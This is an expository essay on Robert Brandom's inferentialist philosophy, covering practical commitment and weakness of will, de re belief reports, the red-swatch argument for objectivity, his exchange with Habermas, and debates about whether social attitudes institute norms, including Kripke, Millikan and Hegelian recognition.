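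Brandom uses the difference between "should" and "shall" to explain *weakness of will*, which is acting against one's own judgment of what to do. A smoker who says "I should stop" attributes to himself a commitment to stopping. If he acknowledged that commitment in the way "I shall stop" expresses, he would stop, provided he was a competent agent and conditions were favourable. The weak-willed smoker attributes the commitment to himself, but this does not lead him to stop. His intentions may also conflict with one another, which Brandom finds no more puzzling than incompatible claims or promises. Brandom counts this as an advantage of his account over theories that define a mental state by what it causes.

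But this account does not fit well with his definition of acknowledging a commitment as attributing it to oneself. By that definition, the smoker who says "I should stop" has already acknowledged a commitment to stopping, and so intends to stop. To avoid this result, Brandom has to require that a practical acknowledgment also reliably lead to action. The difference between "I shall" and "I should" is then causal. That is reasonable, but it makes intention depend more on causes than the comparison with belief suggested. It also brings back Dora's problem, since the smoker may sincerely say "I shall stop" and then light another cigarette, and a scorekeeper must decide from his habits whether he ever meant it.

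### How desires motivate

Brandom's *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (2001), a paper on the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, deals more directly with motivation. Economists often define a person's preferences by what the person is disposed to choose. On that definition a smoker cannot be weak-willed, because he prefers whatever he chooses. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has no preferences among the three, rather than irrational ones. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier therefore allowed people to show their preferences in what they say as well as in what they choose. Brandom argues that a remark can express a preference even if the speaker is not disposed to choose accordingly, because the speaker undertakes a commitment to choose that way. Someone who says "I prefer Bach to Brahms" is committed, other things being equal, to choosing Bach, even if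 they play Brahms every evening.

Humeans will say that this leaves out what matters most about desires: they move people. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for their view in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). He argued that to be motivated is to have a goal, and that a goal differs from a belief in its *direction of fit*. People are supposed to change their beliefs to fit the world, but they try to change the world to fit their goals. Smith counted any state with the second direction of fit as a desire, so he concluded that every motivated action involves one.

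Brandom can accept much of this. Practical commitments have the second direction of fit, and acknowledging them moves people who have learned to act on what they acknowledge. In the 2001 paper he describes a middle position in which an obligation need not motivate everyone who has it, but a properly trained agent is disposed to respond to it. Smith could reply that this disposition is itself a desire. Ana opens umbrellas, stands under awnings and stays in cars when doing so keeps her dry, and on Stalnaker's account of desire, that is roughly what wanting to stay dry is.

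The two sides then agree about what causes Ana's behaviour and disagree about what justifies it. Brandom suspects that much of the Humean view's appeal comes from confusing these two questions. The claim that no one acts without some prior inclination may be true as a claim about causes, but it does not follow that only inclinations can give someone a reason. The American philosopher Warren Quinn made the point with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds off, although he does not want to hear music or news. His disposition explains why he turns radios on but gives him no reason to.

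Quinn's example also causes Brandom some difficulty. If the man said "I prefer radios to be on" and sincerely undertook to act accordingly, turning on radios would still seem pointless. So committing oneself to a pattern of choice does not provide a reason either, unless one is entitled to the commitment. Brandom sets aside what could entitle people to their most basic preferences, and remarks that people may just find themselves with some of these, which is what Humeans say about desires.

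Unwelcome desires are harder for Brandom to explain. A smoker who is trying to stop can truthfully say "I want a cigarette" to report a craving, without meaning that he should have one or that he is committed to choosing one. Brandom could distinguish two senses of "want", as he did with "believe", one for reporting an inclination and the other for undertaking a commitment. That is plausible, but his account would then cover only the second sense, and most people have the first in mind when they say that desire drives behaviour.

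### How strong a desire is

People want some things more than others, but commitments do not obviously come in degrees. Brandom says that practical reasoning is defeasible, which allows one desire to override another but does not determine which one takes priority. His account of preference provides a ranking. A person who prefers A to B is committed to doing X rather than Y when X is necessary and sufficient for A, Y is necessary and sufficient for B, doing both is impossible, and no other commitment competes.

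Ranking someone's preferences does not measure how strong they are. Imagine that Ana prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. Ben offers to swap her film ticket for a place in a draw, where she will stay at home unless she wins a concert ticket. Whether she should accept depends on how much more she wants to go to the concert. Decision theorists use such choices to measure strength of preference. If Ana would be equally happy with the film and with a 60 per cent chance of the concert, then the film lies 60 per cent of the way from staying at home to the concert on her scale of preference. Brandom's pattern does not apply to this choice, because entering the draw is not sufficient for getting to the concert.

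A defender can extend the pattern to uncertain outcomes. Ana would then be committed to accepting the draw when her chance of winning is above 60 per cent and refusing it when the chance is lower. Few people have commitments that exact, but few have dispositions that exact either, so Brandom is no worse off than the decision theorist. The felt strength of a desire is harder to explain this way. A walker who goes without water for a long afternoon becomes thirstier, although their ranking of drinking over not drinking stays the same. This seems to be a change in a feeling and in a disposition to act, not in anything the walker has endorsed.

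### Wanting without language

A dog that scratches at the door seems to want to go out. Brandom's 2001 paper can count this as a preference, because it keeps the economists' notion of preference as a disposition to choose. He calls preferences that are only dispositions "rationally inert", since only what a person can state can serve as a premise. The dog's preference therefore explains its scratching without giving it a reason to scratch. This is easier to accept than what he says about animal belief, because a craving or a thirst seems to depend less on language than the belief that an owner is the President. Even so, the dog will stop scratching at the door if it finds the window open, which looks like choosing a means to an end. Brandom would have to attribute this to a more complicated disposition.

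Brandom needs some such states in human beings too. Before people can share a practice of claiming, each must be able to treat the others as committed and entitled, for instance by relying on what someone says or refusing to. Laurier (2001), in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, argues that these practical attitudes are best seen as already about something, although their content is not yet conceptual. If so, some states are about the world before anyone makes a claim, and a dog's desire to go out could be one of them. Brandom could still say that only claims and intentions have the kind of content a that-clause states, but he could no longer use the giving of reasons to explain every way a state can be about something.

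## How attitudes come to be about things: ascription and objectivity, 1994 to 2000

A belief is about something, and it can be wrong however many people share it. Theories that start from representation easily explain how a belief can be about something, because they treat it as linked to something in the world from the outset. Brandom starts from inference, and in his model each person keeps a separate score and no score is official. If these scores are all there is, it is hard to see how a claim could be about a particular man, or how everyone who discusses him could be mistaken.

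Brandom accepts two conditions that seem to conflict. Whether someone has applied a concept correctly must be an objective matter, but the commitments and entitlements that give concepts their content must come from people's attitudes. The philosopher Peter Grönert calls reconciling these conditions the central challenge to the theory, and he finds Brandom's way of meeting both intricate and somewhat elusive. Part of it is in chapter 8 of *Making It Explicit*, where Brandom discusses how people report one another's beliefs. The rest is clearest in his 2000 argument about a red swatch.

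### Two ways to report a belief

Suppose Dora is at a party, where she sees a man in a dim corner talking into his sleeve and decides that he is a spy. He is her neighbour, Mr Hall, but she hasn't recognised him. Ana has. When Ana tells Ben about it, she can say either of two things:

- Dora believes that the man in the corner is a spy.
- Dora believes of her neighbour that he is a spy.

The first report uses Dora's description of the man, and the second uses Ana's, which Dora would reject. Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* (concerning what is said) and the second *de re* (concerning the thing). W. V. Quine made the contrast famous in 1956, also with a story about a suspected spy. Many philosophers have since taken the contrast to separate two kinds of belief, one of which relates the believer especially directly to an object. Brandom thinks Dora has one belief, which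 Ana can report in two ways.

Ana reaches the second report in four steps.

1. Dora says "The man in the corner is a spy", and Ana attributes that commitment to her.
2. Ana herself accepts that the man in the corner is Dora's neighbour. Dora does not.
3. Anyone who accepts an identity may replace one description with the other. Ana works out the consequences of Dora's claim using her own premises, as she did when Ben talked about whales. By her score, Dora is therefore committed to her neighbour's being a spy.
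4. In her report, Ana puts the description she answers for after "of", and what Dora answers for after "that".

In making the de re report, Ana attributes one commitment to Dora and undertakes another herself. Ben can challenge either one. If he asks why anyone would think the man a spy, Ana can refer him to Dora, but if he doubts that the man was the neighbour, Ana has to answer him.

Brandom illustrates the difference with a trial. A prosecutor thinks the man who has just testified is a pathological liar, and may want to say, "The defence attorney claims that a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The defence attorney, who thinks the man is honest, can fairly protest. The prosecutor should say instead that the defence attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness.

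### What each report is good for

Ben, who was not at the party, is about to leave some confidential papers with Dora's neighbour. Hearing that the man in the corner is a spy gives him no reason to change his plan, because he doesn't know who was in the corner. He learns from Ana's de re report that it was Dora's neighbour. If he trusts both women, he can use "Dora's neighbour is a spy" as a premise and conclude that he should take the papers elsewhere. If he doubts Dora, he still knows whom to investigate.

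Hearers need such reports most when they share few of the speaker's beliefs. In another of Brandom's examples, a shaman announces that the seventh god has just risen. A visitor who doesn't believe in the seventh god can conclude nothing from this. Once someone explains that the shaman uses this name for the sun, the visitor can report that the shaman says of the sun that it has just risen, and conclude that it is morning.

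De dicto reports are better for explaining what people do. The next morning Dora chats happily with Mr Hall on the stairs, because she believes that her neighbour is a harmless retired dentist. Ana can now say that Dora believes of him both that he is a spy and that he is not. By Ana's score these commitments are incompatible, but Dora cannot discover the conflict by thinking harder, so it would be unfair to call her irrational.

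In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), a reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom says that scorekeepers keep two accounts of each person's commitments. One records what the person takes herself to be committed to, given what she thinks follows from what. The other records what she is actually committed to, which each scorekeeper works out from the facts as they see them.

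### What "about" means

Brandom uses de re reports to explain what it is for a belief to be about something. Someone who says that Dora's belief is about her neighbour does what Ana did, attributing a claim to Dora and picking out its subject in words the speaker takes responsibility for. People who couldn't distinguish other people's commitments from their own would have no use for the word "about".

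*A deflationist theory of intentionality?* (2008) compares this analysis with deflationist theories of truth. On those theories, someone who calls the sentence "Snow is white" true says little more than that snow is white, so there is no deep property of truth to investigate. On the corresponding view of intentionality, once we understand reports such as Ana's, we don't need to look for a further relation between Dora's mind and Mr Hall.

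A defender of representation will object that Dora's belief was about Mr Hall before Ana said anything, because he was the man Dora was looking at. Brandom can agree, since Ana's report doesn't create the connection and would be mistaken if the man in the corner had been Mr Hall's twin brother. But anyone who says it was the twin is making another identity claim, which belongs to that person's own score. Brandom therefore explains what it is to treat a belief as being about someone, and holds that we can settle whom it is about only by making and defending such claims. A causal theorist such as Dretske would reply that a causal link had already settled this and Ana merely described the result.

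Another objection is that the four steps make de re reports too easy. Nearly everyone would agree that the shortest spy is a spy. If Ana knew that Mr Hall was the shortest spy, the four steps would let her say that nearly everyone, including people who have never heard of him, believes of him that he is a spy. For such cases, Brandom recognises a stronger kind of de re report, which is correct only if the believer could also pick out the object more directly, for instance with the words "that man". This fits ordinary usage better, but it brings back some of the special contact with objects that the simpler account avoided.

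### The argument about the swatch

De re reports show how Ana can treat Dora as wrong about Mr Hall, but not how a claim could be wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, the last chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom approaches this problem through *assertibility theories* of meaning, which hold that the content of a sentence consists in the conditions under which a speaker may properly assert it.

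Assertibility theories are attractive because they explain meaning by something people do, under rules like those of a game. But people assess an assertion both by whether the speaker had good grounds and by whether things are as the speaker said. A speaker who is wrong despite excellent grounds deserves no blame, but the assertion is still false. Assertibility theorists usually try to explain truth as what people could assert under ideal conditions, such as having all the evidence. Brandom thinks this is hopeless because better information on one point can still mislead people who are mistaken or ignorant about others, and any description of the conditions that rules this out will already rely on the notion of truth.

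Brandom proposes instead to divide assertibility into commitment and entitlement, which together define incompatibility. He tests the idea on two sentences, "The swatch is red" and "I am entitled to assert that the swatch is red." It seems that whenever a speaker may properly assert one, they may also properly assert the other. An assertibility theory therefore can't distinguish the two sentences, although the first is about a swatch and the second is about the speaker. Brandom argues that the sentences differ in what they are incompatible with.

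| Claim | Incompatible with "The swatch is red"? | Incompatible with "I am entitled to assert that the swatch is red"? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational beings never evolved. | No | Yes |
| There is no swatch, but my optic nerve is being stimulated as if a red one were in front of me. | Yes | No |

If the table is right, the sentences differ in content, and Brandom has shown this without using the notion of truth.

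The claim that the sentences are assertible in the same circumstances needs a qualification, which Brandom credits to the British philosopher Crispin Wright. According to the table, someone who accepts the story about the optic nerve cannot be entitled to "The swatch is red" but can be entitled to the other sentence. So the sentences share at most the circumstances of *prima facie* entitlement, which a speaker has before a scorekeeper removes whatever the speaker's other commitments rule out.

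The table itself is harder to defend. Brandom counts two claims as incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Suppose Ana is committed to the claim that rational beings never evolved. That claim implies that nobody, including Ana, is entitled to any claim. But if she accepts that she isn't entitled to say that the swatch is red, she seems to lose any entitlement to say it. By Brandom's definition, then, "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with "The swatch is red" after all, even though both could be true. Brandom could reply that reliable observers are sometimes entitled to reports even when they doubt that they are. This is plausible for someone who is merely modest, but less so for someone who denies that anyone has grounds for anything.

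The second row has a similar problem. If Ana accepts that there is no swatch, she can hardly claim to be entitled to call it red. Wright's distinction helps here, because Ana can say she has a prima facie entitlement, which her knowledge of the trick cancels. It doesn't help with the first row, because nobody would have even a prima facie entitlement if rational beings had never evolved.

Both problems come from the word "I". The argument works much better with "Ben is entitled to assert that the swatch is red." Ana can be entitled to say that the swatch is red even if she thinks Ben was never born. And if she knows about the trick and he doesn't, she can deny that there is a red swatch and still hold that Ben has good grounds for saying there is one. Brandom makes a similar change when he denies that the swatch must be red if he is entitled to say so. He points out that this would be an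 instance of a very implausible general principle, that the swatch must be red whenever any speaker is entitled to say so.

Another version of the argument works even in the first person. Ana can become entitled to "I am committed to the claim that the swatch is red" with her eyes shut, by noticing that she has just said that the swatch is red. But to become entitled to "The swatch is red", she or someone she relies on has to look at the swatch.

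Brandom expects disputes over the details, and says that if a way of understanding commitment and entitlement blurs these differences, that is a good reason not to use it. This is a fair reply if he only wants to show that commitments and entitlements *can* distinguish the two contents. But he still has to choose the right notions without first asking which claims could be true together, or he will be relying on truth. He might look at how people reason from suppositions. Those who ask whether iron would still have rusted if nobody had ever evolved, and answer yes, treat the two claims as compatible. His definition doesn't mention suppositions, so he would have to extend it.

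### Is this enough objectivity?

With these repairs, the argument shows that "The swatch is red" is not a claim about what anyone is committed or entitled to. But it does not settle who is right when people disagree about the swatch.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes objectivity as a feature of every scorekeeper's point of view. One scorekeeper, Ana, distinguishes what is so from what another, Ben, takes to be so, and Ben makes the same distinction about her. They disagree about which claims belong on which side, and nobody has a point of view outside all the others, but they need to share only the distinction itself.

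One reply to the objection that this explains only what is so *according to Ana* is that she doesn't say "according to me" when she says that the swatch is red. The swatch argument explains why adding those words would change the content of her claim. She can also apply the distinction to herself, by saying that the swatch was red yesterday although she didn't think so then, and by supposing that her present view is mistaken in the same way. So she can make sense of the idea that everyone, including herself, is wrong.

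*Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* (2021) finds some discrepancy between the formal and informal standards that Brandom sets for his account, and tries to remove it by reconstructing a mostly implicit argument in *Making It Explicit*. The swatch argument seems to leave such a discrepancy. It separates a claim's content from anyone's attitudes, but people also expect the swatch's actual colour to affect what they end up claiming.

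Perception and action partly fill this gap. Brandom elsewhere imagines someone who counts whatever tastes sour as an acid and believes that acids turn litmus paper red. This person then tastes a sour liquid that turns the paper blue. Even if nobody else points out the mistake, the person is now committed to claims that are incompatible by their own standards, and has to change either a belief about the liquid or a view about what follows from being an acid.

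Some mistakes never come to light in this way. For example, everyone in a community might take whales to be fish and never examine one closely. A modern zoologist would say they are all wrong, but that judgment belongs to the zoologist's score. Brandom thinks we can ask for nothing more, because anyone who says what the community missed has to make a claim. Asked what makes the community wrong, Brandom can answer only that whales are not fish. This answer is better than it may seem, because it appeals to whales and not to anyone's opinion. But it assumes that the community's word for fish already excluded whales, although everyone who used the word applied it to them.

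### Habermas's criticisms and Brandom's replies

Habermas's *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) had also tied the meaning of a claim to the reasons a speaker could give for it, so he shared much of Brandom's approach. He explains its main difficulty in *Truth and Justification* (2003). Philosophers who judge objectivity by a community's practice of justification, and no longer by an individual's private certainty, have to say whether truth is still independent of context. Habermas doubted that Brandom's social account of objectivity succeeded, and criticised what he called Brandom's "conceptual realism".

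Brandom holds that the world consists of facts and that facts are true claims, where a claim is what someone could state, rather than the act of stating it. Facts stand in relations of inference and incompatibility even when nobody draws the inferences. There were facts before there were speakers, such as the fact that nobody was yet using concepts.

Habermas objected that Brandom's account makes people too passive. If the facts are already there, knowing seems to consist of receiving information from the world, whereas Habermas held that people learn by experimenting and correcting their theories. Brandom replied that discovering an existing fact can take a lot of activity. To find out whether a claim is true, people have to work out what follows from it, including what should happen if they do certain things, and then test those consequences.

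Habermas also objected that Brandom treats concepts as things people simply find, not as things they make and improve over time. Brandom answers that people undertake their own commitments but cannot choose everything that follows from them. They try to find out what really follows from what and what the facts are in a single process, as the person with the litmus paper has to.

Brandom suspects that Habermas misunderstood why he talks about facts. Habermas seems to have assumed that Brandom needed a ready-made world of facts because his social account could not provide objectivity by itself. Brandom says that the social account is supposed to explain what people are doing when they treat facts as determining whether their claims are correct, and that facts are not part of the explanation. This makes his position consistent, but his realism can be no stronger than the arguments about de re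 reports and the swatch. He concedes that people may reasonably dispute whether those arguments provide all the objectivity that the mature natural sciences need.

Habermas next objects that Brandom's scorekeeper resembles a member of an audience, assessing what a speaker says from outside, whereas the person a speaker addresses is expected to answer yes or no. Habermas thinks the point of communication is for speaker and addressee to reach an understanding. Brandom accepts most of this description but denies that language has a point. He compares people in a conversation to ballroom dancers, who make different movements and still share a dance. He adds that he can't explain assertion by the speaker's expectation of an answer, because expecting something already involves having a thought with content.

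This is a good reply to the claim that speakers must aim at agreement, but Habermas could make a weaker claim. If Millson is right that asserting requires a way to ask for reasons, then speakers must be able to address one another, whether or not they want to agree.

Brandom thought Habermas's most serious worry was that talk of "normative facts" blurs the difference between what people discover and what they decide. Habermas argued that justifying the rule in Brandom's example, that bank employees must wear neckties, would depend less on facts than on values, such as the link that customers in a bourgeois culture see between formal dress and trustworthiness. Brandom replied that what Habermas calls values are commitments of the people involved, and that it is a fact that they have them, though this fact depends on what people do. Nobody was committed to wearing a necktie until people began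 to hold one another to such rules, whereas the mass of the universe was the same before anyone could state it.

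## The dispute over where the norms come from, 1994 to 2019

Brandom thinks the norms for making claims began, like the rule about neckties, when people started holding one another to them. Critics have asked whether holding people to something can create a norm, or whether doing so already depends on norms. The dispute goes back to the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), where Brandom rejects two simpler accounts of norms. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls that chapter one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. The complaint is serious because the book bases its theory of meaning on social norms.

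### Rules that need further rules

The simplest account, on which a norm is a rule that someone has stated, leads to a regress, because people can apply a stated rule rightly or wrongly. If a bank's handbook requires employees to wear a necktie, someone who ties one round a wrist has misapplied the rule, even though the handbook doesn't specify where a necktie goes. The bank could add that employees must wear it round the neck, but this would help only people who can apply the new rule correctly. If every correct application needed another stated rule, nobody could apply any rule correctly.

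Brandom takes this argument from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and calls the view it refutes *regulism*. It has the same form as Lewis Carroll's puzzle about inference. Just as people must at some point draw a conclusion without adding another premise, they must at some point act correctly without consulting a rule. For example, a dictionary's rule for using "dog" helps only readers who already know how to use the words in the definition.

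### Patterns that fit anything

Another account, which Brandom calls *regularism*, identifies a norm with a regularity in what people do, so a mistake is a departure from the pattern. But any finite run of behaviour fits many patterns. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in 1982. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for the sum of 68 and 57. The answer should be 125, but the person's past answers also fit a rule that Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Answering "5" would depart from the pattern of addition but continue the pattern of quus.

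Whatever a person does next will continue some pattern in what they did before, so departing from a regularity counts as a mistake only if something picks out that regularity as the one to continue. Brandom calls this the problem of *gerrymandering*, after the drawing of odd electoral boundaries to get a desired result.

A regularist can appeal instead to what a person *would* do, including in cases that never come up. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone reliably calls brown cows "horses" on dark nights, and this disposition sets the standard, then those cows are horses in that person's sense of the word. Appealing to what the whole community is disposed to say corrects this speaker, but it doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

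### Treating an act as correct

Brandom concludes that the most basic norms are *implicit in practice*. People can treat an act as correct or incorrect without stating a rule, as the doorkeeper does by admitting one person and turning away another. These attitudes *institute* norms, meaning that the norms would not exist if nobody treated anything as correct or incorrect. Such an attitude is more than a mere regularity because one person is responding to what another has done as right or wrong.

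This is probably not enough. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Haugeland. It describes creatures without language, the conformists, who have an inborn tendency to imitate one another. They also encourage imitation in others and discourage anything unusual. Over time their behaviour becomes uniform, and the uniformity maintains itself because it determines which behaviour they encourage. One could call the result a set of norms and explain it without attributing any thoughts to the creatures.

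The conformists as a group cannot be wrong about their norms, however, since a norm is whatever they agree in enforcing. Lauer thinks this is true of the norms for greetings and folk dancing. But everyone can agree that whales are fish and still be wrong, so norms for using concepts cannot work this way.

One could say instead that an act is correct if people would be *right* to treat it as correct. On this view, a drunken doorkeeper who turns away people with valid tickets doesn't change who may enter. But this explains correctness by using "right", which is itself a normative term. The American philosopher Gideon Rosen pressed this difficulty in "Who Makes the Rules Around Here?" (1997), and Kiesselbach, in *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, describes it as the standard objection to Brandom. If attitudes are only dispositions to react in certain ways, they produce regularities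 and not norms, but if describing them requires normative terms, the account is circular.

In his book, Brandom takes the second option. He holds that there are "norms all the way down" and doesn't try to derive them from facts of another kind. He sets out to explain content. Lauer compares this project to saying what counts as a serve, or as winning a set, which one can do without playing tennis. In the same way, Brandom wants to say what people have to do to count as believing and asserting things, without using the notions of belief and meaning. For that purpose he may take norms for granted, provided that he doesn't need content to explain them. This leaves open where the norms come from, a question he returns to in his last chapter.

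### Two ways to interpret a creature

In that chapter, Brandom asks what theorists are doing when they say that a community's members are committed to something, and he distinguishes two ways of interpreting others.

When Ana says that the dog Fido believes his owner is home, she treats Fido as a *simple intentional system*. She attributes commitments to him and uses them to make sense of what he does, which is Dennett's method in Brandom's vocabulary. Fido doesn't have to attribute anything to anyone to count as such a system.

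Suppose Ana lands on an island whose inhabitants make noises at one another. To treat them as *scorekeepers*, she has to assume that each islander treats the others as she treated Fido. She may interpret one noise as a claim, the next as an objection, and the first islander's later silence as giving up the claim. She therefore attributes to them both commitments and the attitude of holding one another to commitments.

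Brandom uses the second kind of interpretation to explain original intentionality. Fido's intentionality is derivative because Ana supplies the content. If the islanders are scorekeepers, their claims get content from the way they treat each other, and Ana only describes this. So a community has original intentionality if it is right to interpret its members as scorekeepers.

Brandom explains what the islanders have by how someone could interpret them, but this need not make it depend on the outside interpreter. Similarly, if the islanders pay for fish with shells, the shells are money because the islanders accept them, and they were money before any visitor came. A visitor who says that a fish costs about two dollars reports the price in a foreign currency, but doesn't give the shells their value.

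The comparison works only up to a point, because Ana's concepts help to settle what the islanders' word commits them to, whereas her dollars did nothing to set the price of fish. Suppose the islanders call everything with fins *moko*, including whales, and also hold that every *moko* breathes water. Nobody has noticed that whales breathe air. What they say fits two norms, one on which a whale is a *moko* and one on which it isn't. Ana has to decide which norm binds them. In a passage that Lauer quotes, Brandom says that the interpreter does this using "the norms implicit in his or her own concepts".

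Brandom accepts this consequence but denies that it makes Ana an outside authority. Once she holds the islanders to their claims, she is keeping score on them as they do on one another, and they can keep score on her, for example by disputing her verdict about whales. For Brandom, interpreting people as scorekeepers means counting them among those one calls "we", so the interpreter's score is no longer separate from the community's.

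### The view from outside

Lauer considers an observer who records every act of approval and disapproval on the island but declines to say whether any of them is right. The islanders distinguish between what is correct and what everybody takes to be correct, but she finds only that different people have different attitudes. Several critics have concluded that Brandom explains how norms can seem objective to the people who follow them, but not how they could be objective.

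In a related objection, John McDowell argues that a practice could have all the structure Brandom describes and still be "just a game", with moves that are not about anything. A pass in football changes what the other players may and ought to do, and it responds to events on the pitch, but it isn't about anything. Lauer agrees that the first four chapters of *Making It Explicit* do not rule this out, although Brandom writes as if they had already explained content. In Lauer's view, those chapters describe a practice that might turn out to be a language once the later chapters add to it. Lauer argues that, with those additions, the participants must treat one another as thinkers and speakers, because keeping score requires them to distinguish what someone acknowledges from what that person is really committed to. Lauer considers this a much stronger defence than Brandom's 2005 reply to McDowell,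 which was only that such a structure makes it extremely likely that participants treat one another this way.

Lauer thinks the observer on the island is asking for something no observer could have. A visitor from space who watched human beings with the same detachment could just as easily conclude that their conversations were an elaborate, meaningless game. This conclusion would be false, so failing to find norms from outside doesn't show that there are none. Lauer compares the observer to someone who doubts that other people have minds. No further evidence about their behaviour will remove the doubt, because removing it requires treating them as people. To find out what the islanders' norms require, the observer must likewise begin assessing what they do.

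Lauer presents this as the best reading of the last chapter. It is a good answer to critics who think norms must be visible from outside if they exist at all, but by itself it does not answer McDowell. A visitor can join a chess club, learn to tell good moves from bad ones, and criticise the other members' play, yet the pieces still won't be about anything. Joining in reveals whatever norms a practice has, but to show that some of those norms govern claims, Brandom still needs the relations of inference and incompatibility and the de re reports that he describes elsewhere in the book.

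### Is the circle vicious?

Kiesselbach defends the circular side of Rosen's dilemma in two steps. First, several people's attitudes can support one another. If Ana and Ben each treat the other as entitled to correct them, neither attitude is correct independently of everyone's attitudes, but each is correct by the other person's standards. Second, when a theorist says that Ana was right to correct Ben, that statement is, on Kiesselbach's view, itself a practical attitude. The theorist is taking a side in the practice, as any participant could. The circle is therefore in the practice, not in the explanation of it. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012) also argues that normative terms can appear in the account without making it viciously circular.

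Brandom can accept that two astrologers institute commitments when each treats the other as an authority on the planets, though such mutual support may seem too easy to come by. If one of them predicts a flood on Tuesday, the other can hold them to it when Tuesday is dry. Their attitudes create the commitment, but the weather determines whether the prediction is true. Brandom's defence would fail only if it allowed them to make the prediction true by agreeing about it.

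Anandi Hattiangadi raises a harder problem in *Making it Implicit* (2003), which argues that placing norms in practice doesn't avoid the dilemma as Brandom understands it. The community with the hut shows why one might think so. Its members have beaten everyone who entered without a leaf from a particular tree. Suppose that every leaf anyone has shown them was green. Their behaviour then fits two norms, one requiring a leaf from that tree and one requiring a green leaf from it. When a visitor arrives in autumn with a yellow leaf, nothing they have done so far determines whether he may go in. If the answer depends on what they would do, they cannot make a mistake. If it depends on what they *ought* to do, we need a norm for beating people, and the same question arises about that norm.

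Part of this worry is about a regress. Brandom's idea of default entitlement suggests a reply, since it could cover assessments as well as claims. The guard's decision about the yellow leaf would count as correct unless somebody objected, so there could be guards without anyone first establishing a norm for them.

This explains how assessment can get started, but not which norm the guards were following before the yellow leaf appeared. Brandom answered in 1994 that whoever interprets the guards must settle this, using the interpreter's own concepts. If two interpreters settle it differently, each can argue for their view, but neither can point to anything in the guards' past behaviour that decides it. In that respect, implicit norms are no more definite than the regularities Brandom rejected. He can accept this because he thinks nobody can say what a norm requires without taking a position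 on it, but it will not satisfy anyone who hoped that practice alone would fix the norm.

### Norms from natural selection

Ruth Millikan looked for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. She and Brandom both drew on Sellars, but she put more weight on his view that thoughts picture the world, and less on his view that norms are social. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she started from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts spread through the animal kingdom because they pumped, so pumping is what a heart is *supposed* to do. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even if no one knows hearts have a function.

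Millikan applied this idea to Kripke's problem in a 1990 article about hoverflies. When a male hoverfly sees a female pass, he turns and flies to intercept her. How far he turns depends in a fixed way on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. One can invent a rival rule that gives the same result except within a narrow range of speeds, at which the male stays still. If no past hoverfly ever encountered those speeds, the behaviour of all past hoverflies fits both rules. But only the first rule explains why earlier males caught females and had offspring, because the exception in the rival rule never contributed anything. So if a male now encounters one of those speeds and stays still, he has made a mistake.

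This directly answers the gerrymandering problem, and it uses no normative terms that biology can't explain. It also doesn't restrict thoughts to the subjects that concerned our ancestors. Millikan points out that a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, even if no chameleon has met that pattern before. The mechanisms that produce beliefs could give functions to new beliefs in the same way. Words can have functions too, because speakers keep copying the ones that have worked for speakers and hearers.

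Brandom can agree that hearts and hoverflies fail by a real standard and still deny that the standard is the right one for beliefs. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, and false beliefs sometimes do. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be wrong about predators but may live longer than a more accurate one. Millikan replies that beliefs are supposed to correspond to the world because that is how they *normally* help, meaning that this explains why the mechanism survived. Even so, the hoverfly that stays still hasn't broken a commitment. No other hoverfly can demand a reason from it or lose the right to rely on what it said. If belief requires that kind of standing, biological function explains something other than belief. But Brandom and Millikan disagree about whether belief requires it, so this argument cannot settle their dispute.

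Their theories may also be partly compatible. *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* asks whether a naturalistic theory of how animals represent things could fit within an account of concepts that keeps its norms irreducible. Brandom moved in this direction in "The Structure of Desire and Recognition" (2007). In his account there, a hungry animal treats something as food by eating it. If the thing doesn't satisfy its hunger, the animal was wrong and can discover this for itself. The standard comes from the animal's own hunger, and no other animal has to enforce it. A solitary animal can therefore make mistakes in a simple way that his 1994 account had not provided. Brandom still holds that claims and concepts require more than this.

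### Recognition

In *A Spirit of Trust*, his 2019 book on Hegel, Brandom revises his account of how attitudes institute norms. *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (2015), a draft chapter of the book, presents the revision as the last stage in a history. In the first stage, superiors have authority without matching responsibility, and subordinates have to obey their orders. Kant then puts the subject's own authority first. For him, being a self means being able to commit oneself and take on responsibilities, and what binds people is what they acknowledge as binding.

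The well-known flaw in this second stage is that if a person is bound only by what they take to bind them, they can release themselves by changing their mind, so they were never bound. Hegel's remedy, as Brandom reads him, is to divide authority over a commitment between the person who makes it and others. Only Ben can commit himself to a claim, but what it commits him to is not up to him, because others hold him to it. They have this authority because he recognises them as having it.

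Brandom had illustrated the idea in 1999 with someone who wants to be a good chess player. They can't become one just by believing it, but they can choose whose recognition counts. Recognition is easy to get if they regard everyone who knows the rules as a good player, and much harder if they regard only grandmasters that way. Once they have chosen, those players decide whether to recognize them. Similarly, a person is free to call a coin copper or not, but once they do, people who know about metals can hold them to copper's melting point.

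In 1994 Brandom treated attributing a commitment as more basic than undertaking one, but by 2019 he treated neither as more basic. On the later view, someone has a status when they claim it and the people they recognise attribute it to them, provided the recognition is mutual. Brandom also came to explain self-consciousness in terms of recognition. If Ana recognises Ben, she accepts his authority to recognise others, so she recognises whomever he recognises. If Ben recognises her in return, she therefore recognises herself. Brandom uses this argument to support Hegel's claim that nobody can be a self alone.

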